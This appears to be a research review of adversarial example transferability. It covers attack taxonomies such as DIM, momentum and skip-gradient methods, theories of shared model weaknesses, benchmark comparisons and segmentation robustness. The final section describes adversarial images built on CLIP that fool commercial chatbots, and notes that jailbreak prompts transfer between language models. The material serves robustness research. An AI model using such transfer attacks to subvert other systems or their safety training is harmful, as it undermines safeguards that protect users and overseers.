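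They say that their model beats SegPGD-AT by at least 17.6 points (34.6 against 17.0). But their model uses a recent architecture, while the SegPGD-AT model is a PSPNet with an older ResNet-50 backbone. When they applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with that backbone, it scored 11.2 per cent at 8/255, lower than the published figure for SegPGD7-AT. The two scores were measured with different attacks, SEA for the 11.2 and 100 steps of SegPGD for the 17.0, and the PIR-AT model had half the training budget, so we can't tell from them which method is better on a PSPNet. Still, the results suggest that the architecture contributed a good part of the 17.6 points.

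The PIR-AT models also pass the check that the SegPGD paper's VOC results failed. On ADE20K at 8/255, a PIR-AT model scored only 28.7 per cent before any attack, 23.8 on adversarial examples from another adversarially trained model, and 5.4 under a direct attack with SEA. Even this kind of training therefore leaves little robustness on a dataset with 150 classes.

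## How and why do adversarial examples transfer between models?

In their survey, Gu and colleagues define transfer as fooling both the surrogate and the target. For targeted attacks, they require both models to give the wrong answer the attacker chose. They measure transfer with the fooling rate, Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target.

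Their glossary defines the same term differently, as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and 900 of them fool the surrogate. The target misclassifies 450 of those 900 and 30 of the other 100. The formula gives 450/900, or 50 per cent, while the glossary definition gives 480/1,000, or 48 per cent.

The two rates are usually close for untargeted attacks, because nearly every example fools the surrogate, but they can differ widely for targeted ones. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them under common settings, counting every example as the glossary does. One targeted attack succeeded on 57.2 per cent of images against the surrogate and 22.8 per cent against a target. If every image that succeeded against the target also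 succeeded against the surrogate, Q/P would be about 40 per cent.

Neither definition requires the target to have classified the original image correctly. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks. One of its targets, an adversarially trained classifier, got 22.2 per cent of the clean images wrong. PGD examples built on an ordinary surrogate counted as fooling it 22.1 per cent of the time, even though the attack had achieved nothing.

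### The survey's taxonomy

The survey's optimisation-based methods search for a separate perturbation for each image, and most of them are variations on one problem:

maximise over δ: E[ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, f the surrogate, y the correct label and L the loss. T is a random change to the image, and E is the average over such changes. Gu and his co-authors classify these methods by whether they alter the data augmentation T, the optimiser that searches for δ, the loss L, or the components of the model f.

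The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) uses data augmentation. At each step, with a fixed probability, it randomly resizes the image and pads the edges before giving it to the surrogate. The perturbation is still added to the original image, but it has to fool the surrogate even when the image's size and position change slightly.

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the optimiser. It keeps a running total of past gradients, each rescaled to the same overall size, and takes the sign of the total. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one input value is +3, then −1, then +2. PGD would move the value up, down and up again. If past gradients keep their full weight, the totals are 3, 2 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up every time.

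The logit loss is for targeted attacks. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the target class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives that class. Once p reaches 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so later gradients add little in an attack that sums them without rescaling. The logit loss uses the raw score itself, so its gradient stays at 1 and the attack can keep raising the score for hundreds of steps after the surrogate already predicts the target class. Earlier researchers had stopped targeted attacks after a few steps, which made targeted transfer look harder than it was.

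The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) changes how gradients flow through surrogate networks such as ResNet, whose blocks each add their input to the output of a few layers. The path that carries the input forward unchanged is called a skip connection. During backpropagation, SGM multiplies the gradient through the layers by a factor below 1 and leaves the gradient through the skip connection unchanged. With a factor of 0.5, a path through the layers of three blocks has an eighth of its usual weight.

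Generation-based methods use a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The attacker trains it on many images to raise the surrogate's loss, then needs only one forward pass for each new image. Some generators produce a single universal perturbation for all images. For targeted attacks, early versions needed a separate generator for every target class, whereas class-conditional generators take the class as an extra input.

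### Overfitting to the surrogate

These methods all reduce a form of overfitting, a familiar problem in ordinary machine learning. A model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, and a perturbation can likewise fit the surrogate so closely that it fails on other models. Resizing the image, smoothing the gradients or training on many images all make it harder for the attack to rely on peculiarities of one network.

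Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, twice the budget in the SegPGD experiments. The one-step FGSM fooled this surrogate 49.2 per cent of the time, while an attack with ten small steps fooled it 99.6 per cent of the time. But on VGG-16, another convolutional network, FGSM succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time and the ten-step attack 36.5 per cent. Part of the reason may be that FGSM moves nearly every value by the full budget, so its overall perturbation is larger.

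The table shows how much three of the methods add to the ten-step attack. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The averages cover seven undefended targets and five defences but exclude the surrogate, which Wang and colleagues include in theirs.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of 12 targets |
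| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten small steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.6 |
| Momentum and skip gradients (SGM) | 73.2 | 18.9 | 42.1 |

The seven generators in the benchmark averaged between 39 and 73 per cent on the same 12 targets.

Using several surrogates at once also improves transfer, much as more training data improves a model. Momentum attacks built on four convolutional networks fooled the ViT 32.2 per cent of the time, up from 14.5 per cent with one surrogate. On Swin, another transformer, the rate rose from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent.

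Zhao and colleagues found further signs of overfitting. Momentum attacks reached their best transfer within about ten steps, and more steps could make it worse. Attacks on the surrogate's intermediate features transferred best from a middle layer and much worse from the last one, where features are more specific to the model. A surrogate doesn't have to be accurate for its examples to transfer. The IAA method altered a ResNet-50 so heavily that it classified only 34.9 per cent of the test images correctly, yet examples built on it fooled a DenseNet-121 99.5 per cent of the time.

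### Why models share weaknesses

Avoiding overfitting only helps if the two models share a weakness. The survey covers several theories of where that weakness comes from, most in a sentence or two.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute transfer to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Different models trained on similar data learn many of the same ones. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new model on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new model classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

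Tramèr and colleagues (2017) explain transfer geometrically. Small changes to an image in many independent directions can fool a model, and together these directions span an adversarial subspace. The more dimensions two models' subspaces have, the more likely they are to overlap. On handwritten digits, the team estimated about 25 dimensions and found that different models shared a large part of them. They also constructed tasks on which transfer fails, so overlap is not inevitable.

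Demontis and colleagues (2019) found that how well an attack transfers depends on how sensitive the target is to small input changes and how complex the surrogate is. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates tended to give better transfer, probably because their gradients vary less from one point to the next. This fits the overfitting account, but it doesn't explain why the target shares the surrogate's weakness.

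One result from Zhao and colleagues supports the theory of non-robust features. They tested an attack called RFA, which builds adversarial examples on an adversarially trained surrogate. These examples fooled an adversarially trained target 62.0 per cent of the time, while ordinary PGD examples never did. Against an undefended VGG-19, RFA succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than PGD at 72.7 per cent. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on non-robust features, so an attack on such a model has to disturb features that other robust models also use.

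### Transfer between segmentation models

Early studies found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between segmentation models, and overfitting to the surrogate does not fully explain why. In 2021, Gu, Zhao, Tresp and Torr compared overfitting in classifiers and segmentation models. Their adversarial examples for segmentation did not always overfit the surrogate, and those that didn't still transferred poorly. The researchers suspected the cause was the way segmentation models recognise objects at several scales. Randomly rescaling the image during the attack, a form of input diversity close to DIM, improved transfer considerably.

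Two attacks from 2025 use other methods. *FSPGD* computes its gradients from the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its predicted labels, and disrupts the relations between features in different parts of the image. *SegTrans* divides the image into regions and rearranges their content to produce varied copies, so that the perturbation depends less on the overall layout of the scene. Both papers report better transfer on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes than earlier attacks achieved.

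The early results therefore said more about the attacks than about the models, as the SegPGD paper's black-box results on PASCAL VOC also suggest.

### Which attacks transfer best?

Gu and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey, so it can describe methods but can't rank them. They do warn that rankings depend on the choice of target models, citing an earlier study by four of the survey's own authors. In that study, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 models. These are some of their fooling rates with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

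| Target | PGD | SGM | LinBP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2 | 42.5 | 55.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Swin-B | 2.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

LinBP, which ignores some of the surrogate's non-linear steps when it computes gradients, does better than SGM on the two convolutional networks but worse on the two transformers. Most earlier researchers had tested only on convolutional networks, so they would have preferred LinBP and greatly overestimated how well either attack transfers in general.

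Yu and colleagues also counted the examples that fooled all 18 models. The highest share was 5.56 per cent, or 278 of 5,000 images, for DIM with a ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. For PGD with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it was 0.10 per cent. The claim in their abstract that no single example transfers to all popular models is therefore too strong.

Their high rates for spiking networks, a type loosely modelled on biological neurons, also call for some caution. The test images were chosen because the seven surrogates classified them correctly, but none of the surrogates was a spiking network, so some of the apparent transfer may be errors that the spiking networks would also make on the unaltered images.

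Zhao and colleagues looked for unfair comparisons within each family of attacks. Several newer augmentation methods average the gradient over many altered copies of the image, but their inventors had compared them with a version of DIM that used only one. Variance tuning, one of these newer methods, fooled a ResNet-50 68.6 per cent of the time with 20 copies, compared with 65.4 per cent for DIM with one copy. With 20 copies, DIM reached 76.5 per cent. When all five augmentation methods in the study used the same number of copies, DIM, one of the oldest, did best.

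Zhao and his co-authors explain this by input diversity, which they measured by how much each method's alterations changed the surrogate's top score. DIM had by far the largest effect. They rank Admix, the weakest of the five attacks, as the least diverse because it changed the score in the opposite direction, but its change was the second largest in size. The second-best method changed the score less than a hundredth as much as DIM, so diversity measured this way can't be the whole explanation. The study also found that almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD on five measures of image quality, even though every attack had the same budget.

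In the 2026 benchmark, DIM averages 49.6 per cent including the surrogate, compared with 56.6 for Admix and 91.2 for the best method, OPS. Wang and colleagues don't report how much computation each attack needed, although they recommend that others do, and they say that many recent gains come from averaging over more copies. Zhao's result for DIM against Admix therefore still stands, but it doesn't cover OPS, which is newer and may owe some of its lead to extra computation.

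Even so, OPS achieves stronger transfer than the survey describes. Gu and his co-authors call transfer "far from" perfect because it weakens across different architectures and targeted examples seldom transfer. OPS examples built on a ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 90.6 per cent of the time. They also succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time against DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it.

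Targeted transfer has improved too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it was close to zero for most models and attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, the L2T attack, which learns which image transformations to combine, had an average success rate of 78 per cent on the seven undefended targets, compared with 15 per cent for the logit loss. L2T equals or beats the Everywhere attack on every target in Wang and colleagues' own table, although they name Everywhere as the best of its family. L2T almost never succeeded against four of the five defences, while OPS succeeded 36 to 49 per cent of the time against them.

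Absolute success rates vary so much between studies that comparing them is risky. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PGD examples built on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 fooled a DenseNet-121 in 49.0 per cent of cases. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the figure was 79.6 per cent. Differences in the trained weights may account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues point out that newer public versions of ResNet are more robust than older ones of the same name.

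### Models that combine images and text

Adversarial examples can also transfer between models that take both images and text. An attacker can build an adversarial image on an open model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and give it to a chatbot that accepts images. The survey calls this kind of transfer "still very limited", which was fair for the studies it cites. In 2023, for example, Dong and colleagues got Google's Bard to describe images wrongly 22 per cent of the time.

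The judgement is now out of date. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 on a harder test, in which the chatbot's description had to match a different image that they had chosen. Prompts that get around one language model's safety training can also transfer to other models.
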